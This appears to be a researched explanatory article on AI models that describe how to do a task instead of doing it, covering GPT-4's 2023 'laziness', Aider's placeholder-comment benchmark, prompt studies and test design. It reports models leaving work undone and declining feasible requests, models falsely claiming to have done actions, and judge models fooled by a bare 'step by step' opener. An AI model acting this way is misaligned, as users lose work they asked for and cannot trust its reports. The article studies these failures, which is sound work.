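The best-known cases date from late 2023. When Matthew Wensing, a startup founder, asked GPT-4 for a list of upcoming calendar dates, it first suggested that he try a different tool, according to the news site Semafor. When he asked for roughly 50 lines of code, it wrote a few examples and offered them as a template for him to finish. Other users reported getting instructions for doing a task themselves. TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled* quotes a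 reply in which ChatGPT offered a file with a single entry and added, "you can fill in the rest of the data as needed".

The unfinished code and the one-entry file are partial results, while the suggestion to use another tool is closer to only describing the procedure. Semafor does not mention a role or a request for steps in Wensing's prompts. CIO Dive reported that Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School tried GPT-4 informally and concluded that it could still carry out tasks but directed users to do the work themselves.

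OpenAI (2023) acknowledged the complaints in a post on X on 8 December. It wrote that the behaviour "certainly isn't intentional" and that it hadn't updated the model since 11 November. That rules out a later update as the cause, but not the November one.

OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) announced a new version of GPT-4 Turbo for developers on 25 January, "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'". On 4 February OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an update to ChatGPT itself, covered in Nagpaul's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’* (2024). The Decoder noted that OpenAI didn't explain what it had fixed. The January version may not have helped everyone. A user on the forum of the code editor Cursor pointed to a coding test on which it did worse.

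People proposed several explanations:

- **A bug.** Two OpenAI employees attributed at least some of the trouble to a known software bug, according to Semafor.
- **Variation in training.** OpenAI explained that two training runs on the same data can produce models that differ in how often they refuse. It added that a fault might affect only some prompts, which would make it hard to notice, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*.
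- **Cost.** Shorter replies need less computing power, and one estimate put the cost of running ChatGPT at nearly $700,000 a day. Semafor found no evidence of a deliberate policy.
- **The time of year.** Perhaps the model had learned from its training text that people do less work in December.

Rob Lynch, a developer, tested the last idea by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same coding request with a date in May or in December. The December replies were 5% shorter, according to Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?*. Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, objected that the lengths of replies don't follow a normal distribution, according to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy on a winter break?*. Arawjo also failed to reproduce the result with a sample of 240, as Science Times (2023) and others reported. Even a real difference of 5% would be weak evidence of missing results, because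 a slightly shorter reply can still be complete.

User reports aren't enough to determine the cause. People post the failures that annoy them but rarely post successes, so we can't tell from these reports how often GPT-4 did this or whether the rate had risen. Few users repeated a request enough times to rule out chance. ChatGPT also adds its own instructions, which users don't see.

A change in replies also doesn't prove that a model has lost an ability. Earlier in 2023, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley found that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from about 97% to under 3% in three months, but they had tested it only on primes. *ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be* reports that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor got far better results with other numbers. A model that switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "not prime" would show the same fall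 without losing any ability. Similarly, some users who reworded their requests got GPT-4 to do the work it had left to them.

### Code replaced by comments

Omitted code is easier to measure than a lack of effort. Aider is a programming tool that sends a user's files to a model and applies the changes the model returns. Its developer noticed that GPT-4 Turbo often replaced code with instructions to the programmer, in comments such as "…add logic here…". Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes a benchmark designed to provoke these omissions.

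The benchmark has 89 tasks drawn from popular open-source Python projects. In each task, the model has to move one function out of a larger block of code and make it stand alone. A program then checks that the moved function is about as long and complex as the original, so a reply with a comment in place of the code fails. The model mostly has to copy code that is already in the file, so a lack of knowledge or a hard calculation can't explain why it would leave the function incomplete.

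Aider normally asked for edits as pairs of old and new passages. In that format, GPT-4 Turbo passed 20% of the tasks and left placeholder comments in 12 tasks. The developer then asked for unified diffs, a standard format that marks each line as added, removed or unchanged. With unified diffs, the model passed 61% and left placeholder comments in four tasks. The pass rate of an older GPT-4, from June 2023, rose from 26% to 59%, although 28% of the files were too long for it to process.

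The drop in placeholder comments can't explain most of the improvement. GPT-4 Turbo passed about 36 more tasks, but the number of tasks with such comments fell by only eight. The new format probably also prevented other errors, such as edits that Aider couldn't apply.

The developer suggests that diffs help because a program usually reads them, so the model writes exact code rather than informal notes to a person. The benchmark doesn't test this directly. Length seems to matter too. On Aider's earlier set of 133 mostly short exercises, GPT-4 Turbo left code out of only the two or three that involved the most code. Scores fell in both formats when the prompt made popular appeals to sympathy, claiming that the user was blind, had no hands and would tip $2,000.

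These figures show that the requested format can change how often the model leaves out part of the work, even when the task stays the same. Aider sends its own instructions with each request, so the figures don't show what the model would do without them.

### Assistants that promise to act

Many assistants can now use tools, which gives them more ways to leave a task undone. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected 293 requests for something to happen later, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." They gave these to four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

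In the simplest version, the models had no tools, and their instructions contained only the current time and the line "You are a helpful assistant," which is technically a role, but a very weak one. In another version, they had the role of a customer support assistant for an energy company.

| Replies when the model had no tools | Open models, helpful assistant | Open models, customer support | GPT-6.1 Sol, helpful assistant |
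|---|---|---|---|
| Promised an impossible action or claimed to have done it | 45.9% | 30.6% | 4.4% |
| Declined, or told the user how to do it | 41.2% | 57.8% | 81.6% |

GPT-6.1 Sol also graded the replies, including its own. People who checked a sample disagreed with some of the failures it had flagged. If all such disagreements were grading errors, the 45.9% would fall to 31.5%.

The second row combines abstentions with procedures. A typical reply says that the model can't set an alarm and explains how to set one on a phone. Tang and colleagues count these as good replies, since no reminder was possible. They don't separate out the replies that gave directions without saying that the model couldn't set an alarm.

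The support role raised the figure in that row by almost 17 percentage points, which is unusually direct evidence that a role can make a model more likely to decline a task or hand it back. However, these responses mostly replaced promises that the model couldn't keep. The role didn't make the model withhold a result it could have given.

Some models did decline tasks they could have done. Tang and colleagues also gave them a scheduling tool that could handle about two-thirds of the requests. When prompted as helpful assistants, with no specialist role or request for steps, the open models still declined about 7% of the requests that the tool could have handled. The rate was 15% for Qwen3.5 9B and 0.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, while GPT-6.1 Sol declined none.

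These rates apply only to requests of this kind. In logs of real conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the researchers flagged only 0.17% of replies as containing impossible promises or false claims, and a manual check confirmed few of these.

Stronger agents seem to fail mainly by making mistakes in the work. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on accounting tasks with access to spreadsheets, email and other software. The prompts specified the result but usually not the method. The researchers examined low-scoring attempts by the three best models and attributed 59% to 79% of the failures to faulty reasoning. An attempt that only described the work would fit better among the remaining failures.

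### Advice from OpenAI

In its guides for developers, OpenAI suggests that a prompt may need to encourage the model to finish the task. Its GPT-5.1 guide puts "persistence" first in its advice for developers moving from GPT-5. God of Prompt, a marketing blog, reproduces instructions that tell the model to finish the task and not stop at analysis. In the blog's example, a user asks GPT-5.1 to add authentication to a program. Without the instructions, the model lists four steps and asks whether it should carry them out. The blog presents this as a real exchange but doesn't report how often it happened.

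In the "initiative and follow-through" section of its GPT-6 guide, OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "designed to be a more effective collaborator" and therefore more likely to ask questions. Questions can be useful, but they delay the result.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends describing the outcome, including "what the final answer should contain". It also warns that older prompts often specify too much of the process, which can lead to "overly mechanical answers". This gives some support to the idea that asking for steps can interfere with the result, but OpenAI gives no figures and doesn't mention replies that contain only a procedure.

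### Four causes that look alike

Suppose a user writes, "Can you change the toll to £4 in our 300 leaflets?" and gets the reply, "Open each leaflet, find the old toll and replace it with £4." This reply could have at least four causes, and the user can test each by changing the request.

| Possible cause | Why the model might give directions | Change that should help |
|---|---|---|
| Request read as a question about method | "Can you" can introduce a request for help | "Change the toll and return the finished leaflets." |
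| Output length | 300 leaflets would make a very long reply | Ask for one leaflet |
| Missing tools | The model can't open the files | Connect the files and tell the model that it can edit them |
| Trained caution | Changing an official price looks risky | Explain that the council has approved the new toll |

A role or a request for steps could strengthen any of these causes. For instance, a request for steps makes it easier for the model to read the user's message as a question about method, while an adviser's role may make the model more cautious.

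Strict length limits explain less than they once did. GPT-6 Astra can produce up to 128,000 tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a thousand times the limit that cut off the chocolate-bar calculation in the study by Kojima and colleagues. But a model can stop well before its limit, as one did in the Tower of Hanoi test when it left the user to continue the pattern. A model that has learned to be brief will end its reply neatly instead of breaking off mid-sentence, as replies that hit the limit usually do.

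When a model has tools, what it has learned about its own abilities can matter as much as what it can do. Nagpaul reports that some users found ChatGPT denied being able to browse the internet until they typed "yes you can". Models can also claim abilities they lack. When Tang and colleagues told the open models that they couldn't act after the conversation, impossible promises and false claims fell from 45.9% to 25.0% of replies, and replies that declined or gave directions rose from 41.2% to 63.8%. A tester should therefore vary the tools and their descriptions separately.

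Caution can come from training, from separate safety systems or from the prompt. In its guide to GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that safeguards "may occasionally intervene on legitimate work", especially where defensive and offensive work look similar. Tang and colleagues produced caution with a prompt that told models with the scheduling tool to use it when needed and never to promise anything they hadn't scheduled. The models then declined 8.8 percentage points more of the requests they could have met.

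A model that declines to set a reminder despite having the tool may be cautious or may not recognise what the tool can do. The results for individual models suggest habit plays a part. Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3.5 9B were the open models most likely to decline or give directions when they had no tools, and they also declined feasible requests most often once they had a scheduler.

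## How can a prompt be tested for this failure across tasks?

Models sometimes explain how to do a task instead of doing it even when the prompt is plain, so a test has to give a model several versions of the same request and count the replies to each that contain no result. Researchers have compared many prompts across several tasks, but most of their measures don't show whether a lower score came from wrong answers or missing ones.

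### What existing comparisons measured

In *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) tested three models from 2023 on four labelling tasks. The models judged whether comments were toxic, rated the sentiment of film reviews, identified how tweets responded to rumours, and sorted headlines about gun violence by angle, such as politics or gun rights. The prompts varied in whether they defined the labels, whether they asked for a label or numerical scores, whether they asked for an explanation, and whether they were long or short. The researchers tried every combination, using 16 prompts for each task except sentiment, which had eight.

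They reported compliance separately from accuracy. A reply was compliant if software could extract a valid label or set of scores from it, and only compliant replies counted towards accuracy. These measures are close to answer rate and conditional accuracy. The results for Google's PaLM 2 on the headlines show why a tester needs both. The last row is calculated from the other two.

| PaLM 2 on headlines | Without definitions | With definitions |
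|---|---|---|
| Compliant replies | 40.43% | 0.73% |
| Accuracy among compliant replies | 62.05% | 76.32% |
| Correct labels as a share of all replies | about 25% | about 0.6% |

PaLM 2, which often refused this task, gave almost no usable labels when the prompt included the definitions. Someone looking only at accuracy would have concluded that the definitions helped.

Compliance is a stricter measure than answer rate. When the allowed labels included "very negative" and "somewhat negative", the reply "negative" counted as non-compliant, even though it is a partial result. Refusals, invented labels and rambling replies also counted as non-compliant, and so would a reply that described a procedure instead of giving a label.

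Of the four features, asking for an explanation is the most similar to asking for steps. It raised the compliance of Falcon-7B, a small open model, from 33.76% to 54.90% on the rumour task. With ChatGPT, it hardly changed compliance on the sentiment task, but the share of reviews labelled neutral rose from about 20% to 54%, and accuracy fell from 46.11% to 36.21%. Asking for more than a label can therefore change which label a model gives, even when it still gives one. However, the published toxicity prompt required the label before the explanation, so the model couldn't explain instead of answering.

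*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts that combined a role with a request for steps. It covered 20 models, from small open ones to GPT-4.1, and seven sets of questions on maths, everyday reasoning and reading comprehension. Each question went to the model once, with no second prompt to extract an answer, so a reply that only described a procedure could reach scoring unchanged. The scoring program looked for a letter or number of the expected kind and marked the reply wrong if it found none.

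For six of the models, the researchers also tested a role without steps on three of the question sets, so all four combinations can be compared. The table shows results for three of these models on OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions.

| Accuracy on OpenBookQA | Plain | Role | Steps | Role and steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 92.6% | 87.2% | 80.2% | 84.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 88.6% | 88.8% | 47.6% | 36.8% |
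| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.2% | 49.8% | 58.6% | 62.0% |

Asking for steps lowered Gemma's score by 41 percentage points and raised Llama's by 28. The scores don't show whether Gemma reasoned badly, described how to choose an option without choosing one, or discussed several options, causing the program to record the wrong letter.

Some other scores are too low for wrong answers alone to explain. Gemma 2 9B scored 5.2% on the same questions when it was given the role of a comedian. Choosing the same letter every time would score about 25% if the right answers were evenly spread across the letters. So many of the comedian's replies probably had no answer that the scoring program could recognise, but they could have been jokes, advice or answers in an unusual format.

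The same problem may have inflated the study's largest gain. On AQuA, a set of five-option algebra problems, Gemma 3 12B scored 23.2% with "Let's think step by step" and 67.3% with a role and steps. The first score is close to the 20% expected from guessing, although the model solved about 86% of the word problems in GSM8K with a plain prompt. This suggests that the program missed many of the model's answers on AQuA, and the role may have made them easier to find. The combined prompt also told the model to think "before answering", a reminder to answer that "Let's think step by step" lacks.

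Khan and colleagues report that the combined prompt beat both alternatives in about two-thirds of comparisons. But for each model and question set, they reported only the best role and position in the prompt, which they chose using the same questions. They tested GPT-4o mini with eight roles in three positions, so the combined prompt's score was the best of 24 results, while the plain prompt had only one. They didn't test individual differences for statistical significance, and they left out reasoning models.

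Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, were more careful about chance. They gave GPT-4o mini the same 200 questions from each of six datasets under ten configurations, and found that the best configuration on each dataset was never significantly better than the runner-up. They compared plain prompts, worked examples and automatically revised prompts, but not roles or requests for steps. Because they measured only accuracy, and their prompts asked for short answers, the study is more useful as an example of how to compare prompts than as evidence about missing results.

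In *Are Prompts All You Need?*, Binkhonain and Alfayaz (2025) added a role, a request to work step by step, or both to prompts for classifying software requirements. They also compared how well the models classified the requirements, not how often the models failed to give a class.

### Eight versions of one request

A direct test would vary whether the prompt assigns a role, whether it asks for steps, and whether it supplies the knowledge the task needs. Testing all eight combinations, known as a factorial design, would show the effect of each factor both with and without the others.

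| Factor | Off | On |
|---|---|---|
| Role | No role | "You are an experienced historian of civil engineering." |
| Steps | No request for steps | "Let's think step by step." |
| Needed knowledge | A passage about the bridge's paint | A passage of the same length that gives its opening year |

All eight prompts should ask for the result in the same words, such as "In what year did Tarnbeck Bridge open?" If only some of them mention an answer, as in the study by Khan and colleagues, the tester can't separate the effect of the steps from that of the reminder to answer. The tester should also leave the model's output unrestricted.

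In the nearest existing study, *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) asked four models from early 2026 to classify messages that people had sent during economics experiments. One task was to spot promises, and two were to judge how many steps ahead a player was thinking. They gave the models either a one-line instruction or the full guidance written for human coders, and within each version they tried removing the role and switching on the models' built-in reasoning. The table shows how reasoning changed GPT-5.4's accuracy, in percentage points.

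| Task | One-line instruction | Full guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Promises | +9.5 | −1.2 |
| Strategic thinking in a voting game | −11.5 | +1.2 |
| Strategic thinking in coordination games | +19.7 | 0.0 |

None of the changes with full guidance was significant. Reasoning made a difference only when the model lacked information, and then it helped on two tasks and hurt on the third. With full guidance, the role alone never had a significant effect on any of the four models.

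The study doesn't settle the question of missing results because every reply had to follow a fixed data format with a place for the label and none for a procedure. It also didn't vary the role and reasoning together, and it switched on built-in reasoning, which is different from asking for steps in the prompt. Its materials would make a good test with free-form replies, a written request for steps and all eight combinations.

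Leaving a fact out of the prompt creates a knowledge gap only if the model doesn't already know the fact. Wei and colleagues asked models the same SimpleQA question 100 times and found that answers that came up more often were more likely to be right. To check for a knowledge gap, a tester could repeat each question with a plain prompt and keep the questions whose answers vary widely. The main experiment should then use fresh replies, because chance will have made some questions look harder than they are.

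Another option is to test the prompt with invented facts. Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025), in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, generated random rules for strings of letters that were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Some of their prompts explained the kind of rule, and others gave only examples. A tester could similarly invent a bridge and leave its opening year out of the prompt. Any specific year in the output would then be a fabrication.

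The test also needs several wordings of each pattern, chosen in advance, because a single role may have an odd effect. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash's science scores improved when it was given the role of a young child. The roles should include some that advise, such as a consultant, and some that carry out tasks, such as a translator. If advisory roles turn answers into advice, the results for the two groups should differ.

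The tester needs to run each prompt several times because replies vary even when the prompt doesn't. Çelebi and Penczynski cite studies in which 8% to 12% of classifications changed when the same prompt was run 30 to 50 times. With 200 items, eight conditions, three sets of wordings and five runs, one task produces 24,000 replies, which is feasible, since Çelebi and Penczynski made about 703,000 requests. Because five replies to the same item are not independent, the tester should first calculate how often each item gets a procedure under each prompt, then compare those rates across items.

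### Five kinds of task

A prompt may work well for one kind of task and fail on another. The invented requests below differ in what the model has to do and in how easily it could describe the work instead of doing it.

| Task | Request | Knowledge to supply or withhold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | "In what year did Tarnbeck Bridge open?" | The year | A year |
| Calculation | "How much did the bridge collect from 14 cars and 6 lorries?" | The toll for a lorry | An amount |
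| Classification | "Does this letter belong in category A, B or C?" | The definitions of the categories | A category |
| Extraction | "Which firm built the bridge, according to this report?" | The paragraph that names the firm | A name |
| Writing | "Write a notice about next week's closure of the bridge." | The dates of the closure | A finished notice |

Classification prompts are probably the least likely to make a model describe a procedure instead of answering, because they list the possible answers and the model can always pick one. Tests that mostly use short-answer or multiple-choice questions, like the one by Sprague and colleagues, may therefore underestimate the problem.

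Writing tasks may be the most vulnerable to this failure. When asked to write a notice step by step, a model could easily produce an outline or a list of tips, and both look like help with the notice. A notice has no single correct version, so graders would first record whether the reply contains one and then check its facts. If the prompt doesn't include the dates, a notice with blanks for them is a partial result.

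Including the year in the prompt turns the recall task into an extraction task. If the model then gives the year instead of describing procedures, it can copy the year from the prompt, but it may still have been unable to recall it when the prompt left it out.

The tester should report the failure rate for each task separately, because the average may not match the rate for any task. For example, if a prompt makes the model describe a procedure instead of doing the task 25% of the time in one task and never in four others, the average is 5%.

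### The result that would support the knowledge-gap hypothesis

If the prompt and missing knowledge combine to make the model describe a procedure instead of doing the task, adding a role and a request for steps should increase this failure much more when the needed knowledge is missing than when it is available. The invented figures below show this pattern.

| Procedure-only responses | Plain prompt | Role and steps | Increase |
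|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge supplied | 1% | 3% | 2 points |
| Knowledge withheld | 4% | 30% | 26 points |

The difference between the two increases, here 24 percentage points, is the interaction. If the prompt caused procedures regardless of what the model knew, both rows would show a similar increase. If only the gap mattered, rates would be higher in the lower row than in the upper one, but a role and steps would make little difference in either. The conditions with only a role or only a request for steps would show which of the two caused the increase.

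The tester should decide beforehand whether to compare increases in percentage points or as ratios. A rise from 1% to 3% is 2 points and a rise from 4% to 12% is 8 points, but both rates triple. The figures in the table support an interaction by either measure, since the rate triples in one row and grows more than sevenfold in the other.

Accuracy is a poor measure of this interaction. Supplying a missing fact raises accuracy directly, whether or not the model ever described a procedure.

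A tester can compare two explanations by changing how randomly the model picks its words. If ignorance only makes each individual guess less likely, the interaction should appear only when the model always takes the most likely option. If training has reduced the model's overall tendency to guess, the interaction should appear at ordinary settings too.

Abstentions should be counted separately from responses that describe a procedure instead of answering. Suppose the model isn't given the knowledge it needs, and adding a historian role raises the share of procedural responses from 4% to 30% while cutting admissions of ignorance from 40% to 14%. The model fails to answer 44% of the time in both cases, so the role's main effect is to make it warn the reader less often that the answer is missing.

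### Measures and a worked case

Accuracy, answer rate and conditional accuracy describe most of what happens in a set of replies. If *N* is the number of items, *A* the number of answers and *C* the number of correct answers, then accuracy is *C*/*N*, the answer rate is *A*/*N* and conditional accuracy is *C*/*A*. Accuracy therefore equals the answer rate multiplied by conditional accuracy.

The invented case below compares a plain prompt with one that has a role and a request for steps, on the same 200 items.

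| | Plain prompt | Role and steps |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 190 | 150 |
| Correct answers | 152 | 126 |
| Procedure-only responses | 4 | 44 |
| Other replies without an answer | 6 | 6 |
| Answer rate | 95% | 75% |
| Conditional accuracy | 80% | 84% |
| Accuracy | 76% | 63% |

With the role and steps, the model gave 40 fewer answers, but a larger share of its answers were correct. If conditional accuracy had stayed at 80%, the missing answers would have reduced accuracy from 76% to 60%. Because conditional accuracy rose to 84%, accuracy fell only to 63%. A reader who saw just one of these measures could conclude that the role and steps made the model worse at the task (from accuracy) or better at it (from conditional accuracy).

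That rise may not mean better reasoning. If the other answers stayed the same, 26 of the 40 lost answers were correct. That is only 65%, so removing them raised the average. Comparing accuracy on the items that the model answered under both prompts would show whether the prompt improved the answers.

The ranking of real models can also depend on the measure. On SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered 38.2% of all questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28.9%. But Claude left 35% of the questions unattempted, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and when it did answer, it was right 44.5% of the time, compared with about 38% for GPT-4o.

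Both prompts in the worked case produced some procedures, so the tester also needs to know whether this happened on the same items. For example, two items might have gotten a procedure under both prompts.

| | Role and steps: procedure only | Role and steps: other reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt: procedure only | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Plain prompt: other reply | 42 | 154 | 196 |
| Total | 44 | 156 | 200 |

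McNemar's test uses only the items that changed. Here, 42 items became procedures when the role and steps were present, and 2 stopped being procedures. If the prompt made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum, (42 − 2)² / (42 + 2), or about 36.4. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. The exact probability of a split at least this uneven, if the prompt made no difference, is about one in nine billion.

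Small differences are much harder to establish. Krazius and colleagues' closest result to significance was a score of 71.5% against 69.5% on 200 questions, a difference of four correct answers. The exact test gave a p-value of 0.219, which corresponds to five questions changing in one direction and one in the other.

A test with eight conditions allows many comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. Krazius and colleagues used the Holm procedure to correct for this. With three planned comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05 divided by three, the next below 0.05 divided by two, and the last below 0.05. Testing stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. Even a very significant result applies only to the wordings tested, so the tester should check that other wordings change the results in the same direction.

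### Why some scoring methods hide missing results

The tester has to score the model's first reply before sending another prompt. The second prompt that Kojima and colleagues used would turn many of the 44 procedures in the worked case into answers, which could erase the difference between the two prompts being compared. Multiple-choice and fixed data formats have a similar effect because they push the model to fill in an answer.

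In *What's the Difference?* (2025), Hedderich, Wang and colleagues found behavior that fixed-answer formats conceal. They took opinion questions from an earlier study of personas, which had restricted the model to "True" or "False", and let the model answer freely. With one combination of prompt and persona, 20% of the replies used wording such as "partially true" instead of the expected true-or-false style. With another persona, the model sometimes answered on the reader's behalf, although the prompt had asked for the model's own opinion.

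A program that searches free-form replies for an answer can mistake part of a procedure for the answer. If it takes the first number in a reply, it may record "1" from the heading "Step 1", and if it takes the last, it may record the number of the final step.

*Breakdown of Autoregressive Multi-Step Reasoning Under Concentrated vs. Diffuse Attention Head Dropout* (Struniawski, 2026) reports answer rate, accuracy and conditional accuracy for two models that solved 250 maths problems while parts of the models were disabled. In one condition, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a final answer line for 90.4% of the problems, and 80.1% of those answers were right. Multiplying these gives an accuracy of 72.4%, but the reported accuracy was 76.8%. When a reply had no answer line, the scoring program took the last number instead, which credited the model with 11 more correct answers and accounts for the 4.4-point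 difference. Checking whether accuracy equals answer rate times conditional accuracy is a quick way to find this sort of error.

The paper's measures also distinguish wrong answers from missing ones. In Qwen3-8B, the stronger disruption lowered conditional accuracy from 91.9% to 80.5% but the answer rate only from 98.8% to 96.4%, so most of the added failures were wrong answers. For Llama, 8 of the 36 newly failed problems had no final answer line.

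### Judging models

A judging model can read a whole reply, but its verdict depends on the grading rules it is given. In the worked case, SimpleQA's broad "not attempted" grade would probably cover all the replies without an answer, which numbered 50 under the combined prompt and 10 under the plain prompt. The grades would therefore show the increase, but not that 44 of the 50 replies gave a procedure instead of an answer.

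Other grading rules classify the same reply differently. The grading prompt in *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025) reserves "not attempted" for replies that include an admission that no answer can be given, and counts missing critical information as incorrect. A reply that describes a procedure without such an admission would probably count as incorrect, which would lower conditional accuracy but not change the answer rate. In *Cortex*, the judging model receives only the answer extracted from the reply.

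Technical failures can end up in these categories too. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes a test that recorded "not attempted" whenever the judging model failed to return a usable grade. A tester counting missing answers should record such failures separately.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that some judging models often marked a reply as correct when it consisted only of an opening such as "Let's solve this problem step by step."

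It helps to give the judge a clear rule about the requested output. *DUET* (2026), a paper on training models to do and grade spreadsheet work, includes a grading guide with the rule "Judge the file, not the intent". Under this guide, a model fails at the core of the task if the request was clear and it worked out the right values but left the spreadsheet unchanged, however good its analysis. A guide for the bridge question could similarly tell the judge to look for a year first.

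People should check a sample of the judge's decisions. Wei and colleagues read 100 replies from each of SimpleQA's three grades and disagreed with the judging model on only two of the 300. Sampling equally from each grade matters because procedure-only replies may be rare. Under the plain prompt in the worked case, a judge that never labelled a reply procedure-only would still be right about 196 of 200 replies, or 98%. Instead of overall accuracy, the tester should report how many of the procedure-only replies found by people the judge also flagged, and how many of the judge's flags people agreed with.

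A random sample will contain few difficult cases. To find them, Haas and colleagues had a judging model grade each reply ten times with the randomness set high, then read the replies whose grades varied most. Some of these were partial refusals or hedged answers. In one, the tested model explained at length that the series "Severance" doesn't specify exactly how many years a character worked in his department, although the expected answer was seven.

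The people who label replies need written rules as well. Hedderich and colleagues showed participants two groups of ten short texts and asked how the groups differed. Without a hint, fewer than 60% noticed that the doctors in the two groups were mostly of different genders. In another pair, only the crops differed systematically, but 54% reported other differences. Someone who skims a few replies to two prompts and concludes that one gives more advice could make the same mistake. It is safer to mix up the replies, hide the role and the request for steps, and have people label each reply on its own. The labelers still need to see the task, because some tasks are to write a procedure.

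### Asking again for the result

After recording a response that only describes the procedure, the tester can continue the conversation with a short request, such as "Give only the year." Kojima and colleagues used a similar second prompt, but here the tester has already scored the first reply, so the follow-up can't hide the failure.

Suppose the tester does this for the 44 procedures in the worked case and gets one of these two invented sets of replies.

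| Reply to the follow-up | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 30 | 6 |
| Wrong result | 8 | 33 |
| Still no result | 6 | 5 |

In set A, the correct follow-up replies would bring the total from 126 to 156, or 78% of all items, slightly above the plain prompt's 76%. This is good evidence that the model knew enough to produce most of the missing results. The evidence is strongest when there are many possible answers, because with only four options, guessing would get about 11 of the 44 right.

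A correct year doesn't show that the model had worked it out before writing the procedure. The procedure may have helped it find the answer, or the follow-up may have given it another chance. To check, the tester can ask the original question with "Give only the year" in a new conversation, without the procedure. If the model is right just as often there, it didn't need the procedure.

Set B is harder to interpret. If the rest of the answers were unchanged, the model got roughly 26 of these items right with the plain prompt. In that case it could often produce the result, and something still in the conversation, perhaps the role or the procedure itself, was interfering. The wrong years would not necessarily mean that the model lacked the facts and had given procedures in place of wrong guesses. They may also come from the follow-up, since "Give only the year" leaves no room for "I don't know".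 Asking "Give only the year, or say that you don't know it" reduces that pressure, but it may also lead the model to abstain when it could have answered.

The tester should also send the same follow-up after a sample of ordinary answers and abstentions. If the model often replaces a correct year with a different one, its replies to the follow-up are unstable, and a single correct reply after the model describes a procedure is weaker evidence. If the model readily gives a year after saying "I don't know", and the year is usually wrong, the follow-up encourages it to make up answers.

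## Which changes to a prompt bring the answer back, and at what cost?

The change that brings an answer back depends on why it was missing. Suppose a user sends this invented prompt and gets a list of archives to visit:

> You are an experienced historian of civil engineering. Can you help me find out when Tarnbeck Bridge opened? Let's think step by step.

The wording of the question, the request for steps or the role could each have caused this reply, or the model may not have learned the year. Each cause needs a different fix.

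### Asking for the result

A list of archives is a reasonable response to "Can you help me find out", because the wording asks for help. Similarly, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to its Claude models, says that if a user writes "can you suggest some changes", Claude will sometimes suggest changes when the user wanted it to make them. The guide recommends a direct instruction, such as "Change this function to improve its performance." The direct version of the bridge question is "In what year did Tarnbeck Bridge open?"

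The user can also ask for the result in a set place, such as by writing "End with a line that reads 'Year:' followed by the year." A missing year is then easy to spot. Kojima and colleagues got a similar effect by adding an unfinished sentence for the model to complete. Developers can't do this in the same way with Claude models from version 4.6 onward, which reject requests that supply the opening words of the reply. They have to ask for the format instead.

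Zhu, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Chain-of-Questions Training with Latent Answers for Robust Multistep Question Answering*, tested GPT-3.5 on questions about short texts from two test sets, DROP and HotpotQA. They prompted the model to reason step by step and to give its final answer in the form "The answer is _". The prompt ended with two sentences instructing the model to keep the answer short and not to repeat the question. Without those two sentences, the F1 score fell by more than 10% on both sets.

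F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match those of a reference answer. Precision, *P*, is the share of the model's words that are in the reference, and recall, *R*, is the share of the reference's words that are in the model's answer. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). If the reference is "1934" and the model answers "Tarnbeck Bridge opened in 1934", recall is 1 but precision is only 1/5, so the answer gets an F1 of 1/3 even though it is correct.

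The fall in F1 therefore doesn't show that answers were missing. The two sentences were about length, and the instruction to write "The answer is _" stayed in the prompt. Even with every instruction in place, GPT-3.5 often used other openings, such as "Final answer is", so Zhu and colleagues had to adapt their software to find the answers. According to Anthropic, newer models can reliably follow complex formats when told to.

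### Asking for a plan and its execution

The next change is to the request for steps. In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) replaced "Let's think step by step" with instructions to understand the problem, devise a plan and then "carry out the plan". A longer version, PS+, added instructions to pick out the relevant numbers and calculate intermediate results, and ended with "show the answer".

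They tested the prompts on text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from just before ChatGPT. They sorted the wrong answers to 100 GSM8K problems into calculation errors, missing steps and misunderstandings of the problem.

| | "Think step by step" | Plan-and-Solve | PS+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation errors | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Missing steps | 12 | 10 | 7 |
| Misunderstandings | 27 | 26 | 27 |
| All wrong answers | 46 | 43 | 39 |
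| Average accuracy on six sets of maths problems | 70.4% | 72.9% | 76.7% |

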